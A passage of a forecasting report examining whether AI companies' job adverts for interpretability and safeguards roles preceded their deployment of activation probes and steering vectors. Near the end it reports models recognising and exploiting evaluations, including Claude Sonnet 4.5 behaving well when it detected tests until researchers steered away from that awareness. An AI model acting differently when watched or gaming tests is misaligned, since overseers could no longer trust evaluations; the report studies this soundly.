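The Finnish study's model, which includes company size and the year as well as AI adverts, accounts for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in revenue per employee within companies over time. The estimated effect of €43,000 has a standard error of about €19,000. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of companies, so with three companies instead of 721 the error would be about √(721/3) ≈ 15.5 times as large, or some €290,000, nearly seven times the effect. This rough calculation treats all companies as alike, but a more careful one would hardly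 make three companies enough to detect the effect.

The number of adverts is a problem too. Finnish companies that advertised AI jobs at all posted only two or three a year on average, and about half of them posted just one. Imagine an AI company that posts an average of two interpretability adverts a year, at random times. The chance of seeing *n* adverts in a year is then

*P*(*n*) = *e*⁻² × 2ⁿ / *n*!

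This gives a 14 per cent chance of four or more adverts and a 14 per cent chance of none. The company's interpretability hiring would appear to double or more about one year in seven, and to stop about as often, without any change in its plans. If the average were 200 adverts, a chance doubling would be practically impossible. Real adverts probably arrive in batches, when a team gets its budget, which would make small counts even more erratic. Some may also be ghost jobs, which the employer does not intend to fill.

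These studies also mostly measure time in whole years, whereas all three AI companies disclosed activation probes within about six months of each other. Annual data cannot show whether an advert went up three months before a probe went live or three months after, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

The most basic difference is that AI companies invent the technology themselves. Most companies in these studies adopt tools that somebody else developed, so their first advert for machine learning skills may well mean they are starting to use it. Jensen and Schneider excluded companies in the IT industry. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, an interpretability team existed well before Google disclosed its probes, and researchers already on the staff did the work behind them. The company's first interpretability adverts would have pointed to a research programme, years before production use.

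Job adverts can make early adopters look late if the data don't go back far enough. In the Finnish data, which begin in 2013, 5 per cent of manufacturers advertised AI jobs that year, compared with 3 per cent of information and communication companies. Bäck and colleagues think the manufacturers' lead is probably an illusion, because the data miss whatever the technology companies had done before 2013. Anyone who starts collecting interpretability adverts in 2026 runs the same risk.

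Job adverts may not shift from research to other roles as a technology matures. Between 2010 and 2019, the number of adverts mentioning machine learning grew substantially and the technology spread across many industries, but Goldfarb and colleagues found that the fraction for research jobs stayed roughly flat. Interpretability could likewise spread through commercial systems while most of the visible adverts are still for researchers.

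### Can one specialised advert be worth more?

A few specific adverts may still be better evidence than thousands of vague ones. An AI company that advertises for an engineer to run activation probes on a model it serves to customers very probably runs such probes already or means to, whereas a retailer's advert for machine learning skills could lead to almost anything.

The Danish results lend this some support. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of adverts asking for data science and AI skills was associated with 0.63 per cent higher labour productivity, compared with 0.24 per cent for other digital skills. The narrower category was also more closely tied to spending on information technology. In Finland, whether a company had advertised an AI job at all was informative, but the number of such adverts was not. Both findings suggest that a forecaster should read individual adverts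 closely and give little weight to their number.

The comparison is limited because "data science and AI" is a much broader category than activation probes and includes experience with ordinary statistical software. Even an advert that names a specific technology does not show whether the company has already deployed it. A company might want a probe engineer six months before launch to build the system, or six months afterwards to maintain it, and the two adverts could look almost identical. The wording may be strong evidence that the company uses probes or soon will, but to tell whether the advert came before deployment, one has to compare the two dates.

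## What do the skills and tools named in an advert reveal?

Counting adverts that mention interpretability doesn't show how many Anthropic jobs involve it, because the term appears in the company's standard text. Its adverts open with its mission to create "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems" and, near the end, list research that its staff did before joining, including "Circuit-Based Interpretability". Anthropic's *Product Manager, Safeguards* contains both passages, so the count would include it. But the job is to plan safeguards, set priorities and measure results, and none of its duties or qualifications mentions a model's internal computations.

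In July 2026, a job board that carried Anthropic's *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026) showed 408 open posts at the company. If they all contained the standard text, a keyword search would count all 408 as interpretability jobs, and the total would rise when Anthropic advertised more jobs in unrelated areas such as sales.

The standard text in an advert is easy to remove. The data feed for Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) labels the standard introduction and conclusion as separate blocks, so a short program can delete them. Interpretability then appears only once, in a list of optional experience. Where an employer doesn't label the blocks, a reader can compare the advert with the same employer's advert for an unrelated job, such as sales, and delete the text they share.

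Keyword searches miss some relevant jobs and return some irrelevant ones. OpenAI calls its live probes "activation classifiers", so an advert for an engineer to run "classifiers" may or may not involve interpretability. The word "interpretability" can also refer to something else. In its advert for *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, OpenAI welcomes "chain-of-thought interpretability experience", but a chain of thought is the text a model writes while it reasons, which is an output rather than an internal computation. OpenAI also uses its chain-of-thought monitors on training runs, not customers' conversations.

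### One advert over two years

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* is the obvious advert to check. Comparing copies from April 2024 to April 2026 shows which lines are new.

In the January 2026 copy, three of the four duties are research: running experiments, making research workflows reliable and building tools for faster experimentation. The fourth, building tools that help other teams use interpretability "to improve model safety", is internal support, but the advert leaves open whether those teams would use the tools on live traffic. It names Alignment Science, Societal Impacts and Pretraining as collaborators and does not mention Safeguards.

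Anthropic already listed the fourth duty in a September 2024 copy of the advert, more than a year before the shadow deployment of its probe, so the duty is not a reliable sign that interpretability was about to spread through the company.

The example projects in the January copy are also research. One is Garcon, a tool that lets researchers examine a model's internals from a notebook, a document for writing and running code in small pieces. Another is a system to collect and shuffle "petabytes of transformer activations". If one layer produces 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) holds that layer's activations for about 62 billion tokens. Researchers need stores like this to train sparse autoencoders. A live probe can compute its score and discard the activations, so a huge archive does not suggest live monitoring.

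By April 2026 Anthropic had rewritten the advert to focus on infrastructure. The new version described engineering as "a bottleneck" and no longer asked for research experience. It added a duty to help bring interpretability research into "production safety audits", with "real deadlines and high reliability expectations". This report does not count such audits as production use.

In the April copy, the new hire would also help to apply steering vectors and might build a "steered inference system" (inference means running a trained model), which Anthropic describes as being for safety research. The interpretability team runs its own customised software for inference, and nothing in the advert suggests that customers would receive answers from the steered system.

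| Line in the advert | Present by | Use it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Garcon | April 2024 | Research |
| Tools to help other teams improve safety | September 2024 | Internal support |
| Petabytes of activations | January 2026 | Research |
| Steered inference system | March 2026 | Research |
| Production safety audits | April 2026 | Audit |

The rewrite probably didn't give early warning even of audits. Anthropic changed the text of *Research Engineer, Interpretability* between January and early March, since a copy from 9 March already has the new list of projects. It had audited Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders before releasing it in February, so the advert changed at roughly the same time as the practice, or slightly later.

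In August, Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability* offered an early position on a new infrastructure project, and its duties included turning research code into "dependable audit pipelines". The emphasis had moved from experiments to audits over several months, but none of these adverts listed a duty involving live traffic. Anyone who followed only the interpretability team's adverts would have missed that Anthropic's probes had been monitoring customers' conversations since February at the latest.

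### A coding scheme

To compare adverts across companies, readers need rules that give the same result whoever applies them. The scheme below has five codes, ordered from least to most informative.

Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* requires applicants who "have done some work on Interpretability". Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* lists researching interpretability techniques as a duty. In an older post, Google DeepMind staff recruited for a new Applied Interpretability subteam, where the new hire would work on live traffic, helping to make probes that monitor whether people are using a deployed system for cyberattacks.

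| Code | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text | The same words appear in the employer's unrelated adverts | Anthropic's "interpretable, and steerable" |
| Optional skill | The method is in a list of preferred experience | "Interpretability or probes", for Anthropic's safeguards engineer |
| Required skill | The method is in the main list of qualifications | Some work on interpretability, for Anthropic's research scientist |
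| Stated duty | The new hire will study, build or use the method | Researching interpretability techniques at Google DeepMind |
| Live-traffic duty | The new hire will build, run or maintain the method for use on customers' conversations | Probes to detect people using a deployed Google system for cyberattacks |

A few further rules settle most of the doubtful cases:

- Code each sentence or bullet point separately, then give the advert the highest code that any of them reaches. Google DeepMind's AGI safety advert has one duty to implement control systems "in production" and another to research interpretability. Someone who read the two together could wrongly conclude that the job puts interpretability into production.
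- Count only methods that use a model's internals, such as probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and circuits. "Classifier" alone does not count.
- Treat the list that Anthropic heads "You may be a good fit if you" as required skills, and the list for "strong candidates" as optional. Anthropic encourages people to apply without meeting every qualification, so even its required skills are not strict.
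- Code a plan to explore a method as a stated duty, even if the team works on live traffic. For the live-traffic code, the new hire must build, run or maintain something meant for that traffic.

Two people should code the same adverts independently and compare their answers. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because most adverts contain nothing but standard text. Suppose each reader puts 90 of 100 adverts in that category, and they agree on 92 about whether the advert belongs there. Random coding in the same proportions would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

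κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.56 is low enough that the readers should probably discuss their disagreements and tighten the rules before using the results in a forecast.

### The vocabulary of production

The words used alongside a method in an advert help show how close the job is to customers. A researcher can wait an hour for a result or tolerate a tool that sometimes fails, but a live service has to respond quickly and reliably. Cunningham and colleagues report that the original version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23 per cent to computing costs, and that this increase and the refusal rate limited its use. Engineers who work on live safeguards therefore have to care about cost and false alarms.

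| Words in an advert | Why they suggest a live service |
|---|---|
| Latency, real-time | A customer is waiting for the answer |
| Serving, throughput, capacity | The system has to keep up with everyone's requests |
| False-positive rate | Mistakes block legitimate users |
| Compute overhead | The company pays the extra cost on every conversation |
| Rollback, alerting, on-call | Someone has to fix failures quickly, at any hour |

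Words such as "experiments", "toy scenarios", "notebook", "visualisation" and "publish" suggest research.

Production terms in an advert don't show that a job involves interpretability unless the advert also names a method that uses the model's internals. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* lists latency, false-positive rates, rollback procedures and on-call work. Anthropic's *ML Infrastructure Engineer, Safeguards* adds throughput and a duty to "productionize safety research". Both jobs are clearly close to live systems, and the people hired may well run probes, since Anthropic uses a probe as its first check on conversations. But neither advert names such a method, so both receive the standard-text code for interpretability.

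Some words in the adverts are ambiguous. "Production" can describe the model that researchers study, as when Anthropic's January advert calls Claude Sonnet one of its "production language models". The "interventions" in the product manager's advert are measures against misuse, which may not involve changing activations.

"Inference" is especially easy to misread because it can refer to research software or to the code that serves customers. Anthropic's interpretability team has customised inference software for its research, whereas Google DeepMind's recruiters describe the difficulty of getting access to model internals in "highly optimized inference code". Google DeepMind's wording is a much better sign of production use, because companies optimise the code that serves customers. The recruiters also write that a colleague had already helped to implement safeguards based on model internals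 "in production models". If those safeguards went live, Google's production use predates its January 2026 paper on probes.

### The scheme applied to four adverts

Anthropic's Safeguards Labs advert, posted on 9 July 2026, is for a new research team that tests defences, some of them on "subsets of traffic", before other Safeguards teams put them into production. Although the team works close to customers, experience with "interpretability methods like steering vectors" is only a preferred qualification, which applicants can also meet with experience of red teaming or jailbreak research.

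Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Safety Oversight, DeepMind* (2026), posted on 25 July, is harder to code. The team monitors production traffic, and one of the engineer's duties is to "think critically about novel methods for monitoring using model activations" and other sources of information. The engineer would also build classifiers, but the advert doesn't specify whether these use activations. It is coded as a stated duty under the rule about exploring a method.

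OpenAI's advert for a *Researcher, Alignment Interpretability*, which was open in September 2026, states only research duties. The researcher would develop and publish techniques for understanding a network's representations, and build infrastructure for studying model internals.

In the last advert, Goodfire says engineers could turn research methods into "production models" that prevent reward hacking, or build a "highly available" store for activations from training and inference. A highly available store keeps working when parts of it fail, which is a production requirement. However, Goodfire sells interpretability to other companies, so its "production" may mean a tool that a customer uses during training. Its *Machine Learning Engineer* advert is ambiguous in the same way, because it includes a duty to deploy to customers, and an AI developer that receives a tool may not run it on its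 own users' conversations.

| Advert | Code for interpretability | Production words nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Safeguards Labs | Optional skill | "Subsets of traffic", real-time safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Safety Oversight | Stated duty | Large-scale production traffic |
| OpenAI, Alignment Interpretability | Stated duty | None |
| Goodfire, engineering | Stated duty | "Highly available", deployment to customers |

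None of the four adverts is coded as live-traffic work, although Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all running probes on live traffic by then. An advert that doesn't mention such work is therefore weak evidence that a company isn't deploying interpretability. The clearest descriptions of live work come from informal posts by staff, including Google DeepMind's post for Applied Interpretability and *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. The staff who wrote them knew the projects and were trying to interest specialists, so a forecaster should probably read such posts before the official careers page.

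The official text of an advert may reveal little. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Interpretability*, from June 2025, and *Researcher, Interpretability*, from May 2026, describe the team in the same words. OpenAI's activation classifiers became public a month after the second advert, so anyone watching the description for changes would have had no warning of them.

An advert's wording can also change when the company's practice has not. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), posted on 7 April, mentions neither interpretability nor probes. A Google DeepMind advert with the same title, posted on 18 June, lists "model interpretability and probes" as an optional skill. Google had already disclosed its Gemini probes in January, so the added phrase did not mean they were new.

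The June advert also closely resembles Anthropic's advert for a safeguards engineer. Both list experience with probes as optional, and both include work on combining signals from different contexts to find coordinated misuse. One company may have copied the other, so a phrase that appears in both adverts may not be two independent pieces of evidence.

### What each method suggests

Probes are the method most likely to indicate live monitoring, because they need little compute and do not alter the model's answer. Google DeepMind's recruiters point out that fine-tuning a model to act as a classifier can change its behaviour, so a company might prefer a probe even if it is less accurate. An advert that asks a safeguards engineer to maintain probes is therefore good evidence of monitoring, but readers can infer little from it about whether the company will start to edit activations.

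Steering vectors are a more ambiguous sign, because researchers and auditors use them too. They would count as production use only if customers received the steered answers. The Safeguards Labs advert appeared a month after Anthropic withdrew its plan for Claude Fable 5, but one optional skill on a research team doesn't show that Anthropic was reviving that plan.

A mention of sparse autoencoders in an advert mostly indicates research or audits. Google DeepMind's recruiters wrote that they would rather try simple probes first. A mention of circuits indicates research even more strongly. Anthropic asks its research scientists to find and analyse them, and no company has announced that it edits circuits in a model it serves. So a job that involved using circuits on live traffic would be much more surprising than one that involved using probes, and would deserve more attention.

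A named tool can also be years out of date. In April 2024 Anthropic wrote in its interpretability engineer advert that superposition, in which a network packs several concepts into the same units, had become "primarily an engineering challenge". It cited progress with dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders. The production tools that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI later disclosed were probes, a simpler method, although a forecaster might reasonably have expected sparse autoencoders to come next.

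The same advert listed Garcon as an example project in April 2024, and Anthropic still listed "Building Garcon" two years later. The January 2026 copy describes research on Claude Haiku 3.5 as the team's "most recent work", although Anthropic was already using Haiku 4.5 in its safeguards. Recruiters evidently reuse old text, so a forecaster should date each line from the earliest copy that contains it and give more weight to a newly added duty than to an impressive tool listed for years.

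## Did adverts for safeguards and product teams come before or after deployment?

The official adverts mostly came after deployment. Anthropic and Google both ran probes on customers' conversations before mentioning probes in their adverts for safeguards engineers. Recruitment posts by their staff gave earlier notice, and one from Google DeepMind described probes that the company had not yet built. The order is unknown for OpenAI.

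### An advert that changed while it was open

The best evidence on timing is an advert for an engineer on Anthropic's Safeguards team (number 4949336008 on the company's job board). Anthropic first published it on 9 October 2025 and still listed it at the end of August 2026. By then, Anthropic had rewritten almost all of the advert except the company's standard text.

In a copy of Anthropic's job advert *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards* from 9 January 2026, the engineer's main duty is to build models that detect unwanted behaviour by Claude's users and to connect those models to the live service. The engineer would also study reports of inappropriate accounts and tell research teams about patterns of abuse. The optional experience includes reinforcement learning and large-scale data processing, but not interpretability or probes.

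By 18 March, Anthropic had added "Interpretability or probes" to the optional experience, which listed six items. It had also replaced the duties. The engineer would now look for harms that span several conversations, such as coordinated cyberattacks, protect Claude against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), and research automated red-teaming (using software to attack a model to find its weaknesses).

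| | 9 January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards | ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards |
| Department | Safeguards (Trust & Safety) | AI Research & Engineering |
| Salary | $315,000–425,000 | $350,000–500,000 |
| Main duties | Detecting abuse and enforcing the rules | Classifiers, coordinated attacks, prompt injection, red-teaming research |
| Interpretability or probes | Not mentioned | Optional experience |

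Anthropic seems to have decided to hire someone closer to a researcher. It put "Research" in the job title, raised the top of the salary range by 18 per cent and stopped asking for SQL and data mining, which are common skills for analysing company data. People with research backgrounds are more likely to have worked with probes, so the new phrase may be a by-product of that decision rather than a sign of a new plan for probes.

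The safeguards job's new department supports the same interpretation. The job moved into "AI Research & Engineering", the label Anthropic had used in January for its interpretability research vacancy. But the engineer would still join the Safeguards ML team, and Anthropic may simply have reorganised its careers page.

These changes may not have happened at the same time. The new duties were public by 18 March and the new salary by 1 May, but the earliest evidence of the new department is from August.

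### What the dates on an advert mean

Anthropic publishes its vacancies through Greenhouse, a recruitment system. Greenhouse's *Job Board API*, the documentation for its data feed, includes a first-published date and an updated date but doesn't define either. According to CData, which makes software for extracting Greenhouse data, these are the dates when the employer first set the advert live and last updated it.

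Neither date shows when a particular phrase appeared, and combining them can mislead. Anthropic's August record has a first-published date of 9 October 2025, but the January copy shows that the company wrote some of the text months later. Someone who downloaded only the August record would probably conclude, wrongly, that Anthropic had wanted experience with probes since 9 October, 53 days before its shadow deployment began on 1 December, and that the advert was therefore a leading indicator.

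The updated date, 21 August 2026, doesn't show when the phrase was added, because it was there by March. Anthropic may have made an important change that day or just corrected a typo.

Other websites copy adverts and attach their own dates, which may not show when a vacancy opened. On the job board of Accel, a venture capital firm, Anthropic's rewritten advert is dated 8 March 2026, five months after the vacancy opened. On the board of Index Ventures, another venture capital firm, the same vacancy (Anthropic, 2026) is labelled "Last Published Jul. 13, 2026", nine months after it opened.

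Employers can also unintentionally make an old vacancy look new. Greenhouse's *Automatically publish or unpublish a job post* explains how to schedule an advert to go up one week, come down the next and then go up again. A recent posting date is therefore weak evidence that a company has a new need.

8 March may not be the day Anthropic rewrote the safeguards advert. Anthropic's interpretability research vacancy is dated 7 March on another job site. The two dates were a Saturday and a Sunday, so an automatic refresh of many adverts is at least as likely as two separate edits.

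Stored copies are more reliable, but they only give a range of dates for a change. If the last copy without a phrase is from day *a* and the first copy with it is from day *b*, the employer added the phrase between those days. The phrase therefore followed a deployment on day *d* by between *a* − *d* and *b* − *d* days. If both numbers are positive, the phrase came after the deployment, and if both are negative, it came before. If one is negative and the other positive, the copies don't show which came first.

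A phrase's presence in another company's copy of an advert is good evidence that the employer had already written it, but its absence is poor evidence that the employer hadn't, because the copy may be out of date. On 25 June 2026, Accel's job board showed Anthropic's vacancy with the new title above the old duties and salary, more than three months after the new text became public. Day *a* should therefore come from the employer's own website, as the copy of 9 January does.

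### How far behind was Anthropic's advert?

For the phrase "Interpretability or probes", *a* is 9 January 2026 and *b* is 18 March 2026. Whether the phrase came before or after deployment depends on which deployment counts as the first.

| Anthropic deployment | Date | When the phrase appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on every Opus turn, type not stated | By 10 September 2025 | At least 121 days later |
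| Activation probe in a shadow deployment | From 1 December 2025 | 39 to 107 days later |
| Six cybersecurity probes with Claude Opus 4.6 | About 6 February 2026 | Between 28 days earlier and 40 days later |

The first row shows a lag of at least four months, but only if the staff recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, referred to activation probes.

The shadow deployment certainly used an activation probe, so it is a more cautious starting point, and the advert still came more than five weeks later. The order is unknown only if deployment must involve a probe that could affect customers.

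Anthropic opened the vacancy itself in October, before the shadow deployment. By January at the latest, the duties included putting detection models into production. Somebody hired through the advert could have worked on the Opus 4.6 probes. But a company that used only ordinary classifiers could have listed the same duty, so an outsider could not have predicted probes from it.

The staff post was a much better source. It advertised several jobs, including management roles, and was public by 10 September 2025. It appeared after the deployment but about four months before Cunningham and colleagues' paper described Anthropic's probe in detail, in January 2026. The post would be more useful to a forecaster whose question depends on public confirmation than to one who wants to know what Anthropic will do next.

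### Steering vectors at Safeguards Labs

Anthropic's adverts for Safeguards Labs show that finding an earlier copy of an advert can reverse the apparent order of events. The senior vacancy of 9 July 2026, which listed experience with steering vectors as optional, came a month after Anthropic announced and withdrew its plan for Claude Fable 5. Judging by those dates alone, the advert seems to have followed the announcement.

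But Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, an advert for a less senior job on the same team, included the same phrase by 18 April, 52 days before Anthropic announced the Fable 5 safeguard. A forecaster who predicted from that phrase in April that Anthropic would consider steering customers' conversations would have been right.

The advert and the Fable 5 plan may be unconnected, since applicants could meet the advert's optional qualification without knowing about steering. The team's stated work is to detect misuse, find malicious accounts and strengthen the model's safeguards, whereas the Fable 5 plan was to make the model less useful for AI development. Anthropic never confirmed that it steered any customer's conversation, so the advert preceded an announcement rather than a known deployment.

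Still, adverts for Safeguards Labs ought to come early, because the team tests ideas before other teams put them into production. Anthropic planned to employ about three researchers there for every software engineer. Someone hired to work on a new method would probably start before it reached most customers. However, the engineers also decide when to abandon an idea, and most ideas at this stage presumably fail. The team's adverts might therefore give more warning than adverts for the other Safeguards teams, but with more false alarms.

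### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's advert for its Frontier Safety Mitigations team changed in much the same way as Anthropic's. The London advert posted on 7 April 2026 does not mention probes, but the version posted on 30 April lists them as optional experience. If the 7 April text was current, Google began using probes at least nine weeks before the advert mentioned them.

On 6 April, Google DeepMind's careers page, *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity*, carried a notice that its vacancies were moving to Google's main careers site. The advert of 7 April may therefore be an older one that reached the new site that day. The earliest known date for an advert mentioning probes is 30 April, but one could have appeared on the old site before then.

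If either company copied the other's advert, it was probably Google DeepMind. Anthropic's advert was public six weeks earlier. Google DeepMind's has Anthropic's four new duties in the same order, with one about suspending abusive accounts in the middle. If Google DeepMind did copy them, the mention of probes is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than of a change at Google. Google DeepMind then reused most of its text for the American version in June.

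When Google DeepMind advertised for its Applied Interpretability subteam, a colleague of the recruiters had already helped build safeguards against violations of Google's ordinary safety policies. Probes to detect cyberattacks were still only planned, and the recruiters expected their subteam to build and test them.

The post has no clear date, but its wording shows that it came after the first safeguards and before the cyberattack probes, which Google disclosed in January 2026. This assumes that the planned probes and the disclosed ones belong to the same effort, which seems likely because both concern cyberattacks on a deployed Google model.

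Google DeepMind still listed interpretability among its research team's hiring priorities in July 2026. Research hiring continued after deployment, so a forecaster shouldn't wait for research adverts to disappear before concluding that a method is in use.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's adverts are consistent with almost any conclusion about timing. One of them, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, is for someone to apply techniques from fields such as interpretability "to ensure the safety of OpenAI's deployed models". This role is closer to production than those in the research adverts, though the advert doesn't mention activation classifiers or any other specific method.

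The earliest known copy of OpenAI's advert is from 10 August 2026, about six weeks after its activation classifiers became public. But the advert has no publication date, so OpenAI could have posted it long before those classifiers existed.

Another undated vacancy suggests that OpenAI mentioned interpretability deliberately in the Frontier Risk Mitigations advert. OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight* would build AI monitors to detect misuse. Two of the duties match the Frontier Risk Mitigations advert word for word, so OpenAI probably wrote both from one template. The Safety Oversight advert lists experience in areas such as reinforcement learning from human feedback as a requirement, but does not mention interpretability or probes, even though building monitors is the job closest to OpenAI's known use of probes.

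OpenAI was advertising for interpretability researchers by 21 June 2025, twelve months before the activation classifiers. The advert describes research into how models represent information, which OpenAI might have wanted whether or not it planned to put probes on its products. But a job site's copy has the label "Safety Systems", the part of the company responsible for deploying models safely, so sorting vacancies by department could wrongly suggest that a safeguards advert came a year before the classifiers.

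### First known advert and first known use

The table includes informal recruitment posts as well as official adverts, because the answer depends on which are counted. All the vacancies are on safety teams rather than ordinary product teams. The table does not cover Meta, xAI or vendors such as Goodfire, which may also have such vacancies.

| Company and use | First known recruitment text | First known use | Which came first? |
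|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, probes of unstated type | Staff post, by 10 September 2025 | Already running when staff wrote the post | Use |
| Anthropic, activation probe in a shadow deployment | Safeguards advert, between 9 January and 18 March 2026 | 1 December 2025 | Use, if only official adverts count |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity probes with Opus 4.6 | Safeguards advert, between 9 January and 18 March 2026 | About 6 February 2026 | Cannot be established |
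| Anthropic, steering vectors | Safeguards Labs advert, by 18 April 2026 | None confirmed; announced 9 June 2026 | Advert came before the announcement |
| Google, early safeguards using model internals | Applied Interpretability post, undated | Already built when staff wrote the post | Use, if the safeguards went live |
| Google, cyberattack probes | Applied Interpretability post, undated | By January 2026 | Recruitment post |
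| Google, cyberattack probes, official adverts only | Frontier Safety Mitigations advert, by 30 April 2026 | By January 2026 | Use, unless an earlier advert existed |
| OpenAI, activation classifiers | Frontier Risk Mitigations advert, by 10 August 2026 | By June 2026 | Cannot be established |

The rows are not independent. Three rely on just two staff posts, and two more rely on a single phrase in one Anthropic advert. Counting the answers in the last column would therefore give a misleading estimate of how often adverts come before deployment.

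### First use and wider use

An advert could lag behind a company's first use of a method but still come before wider use. At first, the company may rely on the researchers who invented the method. If it works, the company will want it on more models and against more kinds of harm, and may then need to recruit. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all disclosed probes, so only wider use remains to be forecast at these companies.

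Google DeepMind's Applied Interpretability job post fits this argument because it described the cyberattack probes, Google's best-documented use of interpretability, before they were deployed. The first project had solved difficult infrastructure problems, so the recruiters expected later projects to take much less work. They wanted someone to help with these, including the probes. The post would barely have affected a count of vacancies, because it advertised one job on a subteam that would start with two members, its leader and the new hire.

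Anthropic's case is less helpful. The company extended its probes to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, before the new wording appeared in its safeguards advert. Their extension to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 may also have come first. An outsider would need to know which models released since March have new probes, and for which harms, to tell whether the advert preceded any later expansion.

Adverts for other kinds of staff might give some warning of new harms. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that Anthropic had 32 vacancies in misuse prevention, covering areas such as explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. Some were for enforcement analysts, who need no knowledge of interpretability. But a probe has to learn from labelled examples, and somebody has to decide which requests about radioactive material are dangerous. An advert for that person could in principle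 appear before an advert for the engineer who trains the probe. That person's work could just as easily support an ordinary classifier or more checking by hand, so the advert alone is slight evidence for interpretability.

The number of models and harms covered by probes is a better measure of wider use than growth in staff. A company might recruit ten engineers to maintain the probes it already has, or use automated design to build many more without recruiting anyone. Adverts can be tested against this measure of coverage.

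Wider use might also mean use by more companies. Beneath Anthropic's staff post, a reader asked whether the company would keep publishing its safeguards research so that others could adopt it, and the reply was "We certainly plan to!" Another commenter, an Anthropic employee who used to work at Google DeepMind, had been influenced by Anthropic's work while there. An advert that appears after its own company has deployed a technique could therefore still appear before a competitor deploys it. For example, Anthropic's phrase about probes was public by 18 March, and OpenAI's activation classifiers became public in June. But Anthropic's January paper was an earlier signal, and it was more useful to a competitor because it explained how to build such a probe.

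The main problem with the argument from wider use is that a company's first use of a method already makes wider use likely. Once the company has paid for the infrastructure, a second probe costs little, so it would probably add more even if it never advertised. Adverts help predict wider use only if companies that advertise expand their use faster than companies that have deployed the same method and don't advertise. Three companies are too few to show this.

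A forecaster could begin to test whether adverts come before deployment by looking at new cases. The Frontier Safety Mitigations adverts cover chemical, biological and nuclear risks and harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks, whereas the probes that Google disclosed in January are meant to detect cyberattacks. The forecaster could predict now that Google will disclose a probe for one of the other harms by October 2027, and write down beforehand what would count. If Google does, the forecaster would still have to check that the probe went live after April 2026, because Google may already have been running it when the advert appeared.

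## Does moving interpretability staff closer to products signal deployment?

Moving interpretability staff closer to products can signal deployment, but the changes companies have announced so far are weak evidence of it. Google DeepMind gave its interpretability team more practical goals in 2025, and Anthropic described a similar change in December 2026. Both changed what their researchers work on, but neither is confirmed to have transferred its interpretability team to a product group. Anthropic's announcement also came nearly ten months after the company began using probes on customers' conversations.

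### Four kinds of change

Suppose a company permanently transfers its five probe researchers to its safeguards team. Their new manager is responsible for defences that have to work every day, so the researchers would probably spend their time on speed, false alarms and breakdowns. The transfer is strong evidence that the company uses probes or soon will, because a safeguards manager has little other use for five probe specialists. It doesn't show whether probes are already in use, since the company may want the researchers either to build a new probe or to maintain one that is already running.

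The company could instead lend the researchers to the safeguards team for three months. That suggests a particular project needs them, but it is weaker evidence of a lasting commitment because they keep their research manager and return to their old team afterwards.

A company could also leave its interpretability team where it is and ask for results that are useful within a year or so, instead of long-term theory. This should produce methods that are easier to deploy. But someone outside the team still has to decide to deploy them, and the methods may turn out to be more useful for audits.

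Finally, the team may get a new boss for administrative reasons, such as an executive leaving. If the researchers carry on with the same work, the change is very weak evidence about deployment, although it could affect their budget or access to models.

| Change | New manager? | New work? | What it predicts | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a safeguards or product team | Yes | Yes | Building or maintaining a live system | New affiliations on papers and staff profiles |
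| Loan | No | Yes, for a limited time | One project | Names in acknowledgements, or a published agreement |
| Applied goals | No | Yes | More usable methods and more audits | A post about priorities, then different papers |
| Administrative move | Yes | No | Little by itself | A press report or a message from an executive |

An internal transfer would be the most informative change for a forecaster, but it is also one of the hardest to see. Outsiders can usually learn more about a team's work than about who manages it, because researchers publish their priorities, partly to attract recruits, while a transfer may leave no public trace except a new job title on somebody's profile. Department labels on job adverts are a poor substitute, as Anthropic's relabelled safeguards vacancy showed.

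### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for a nearly complete account of how a neural network works. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had spent the past year moving towards "pragmatic interpretability". They wrote that the team now tries to solve problems that stand between today's AI and a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

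One of the researchers' reasons was disappointment with the older approach, both in their own work and in other people's. One reason this approach can fail is that when researchers disable part of a network to find out what it does, other parts may compensate and make the result misleading. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools over many steps. Meanwhile, models had begun to behave in ways that seemed worth investigating, such as recognising tests or exploiting flaws in them. But the researchers now think the strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems to have an impact.

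Their leading example came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains how Anthropic's researchers got round this. They ran the evaluation again while steering the model away from the direction *d* that separates a prompt about being in a test from one about talking to a real user:

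*h*′ = *h* − *αd*

Here *h* is the model's activations, and *α* sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of research on them, did no better than this direction, which came from a single pair of prompts.

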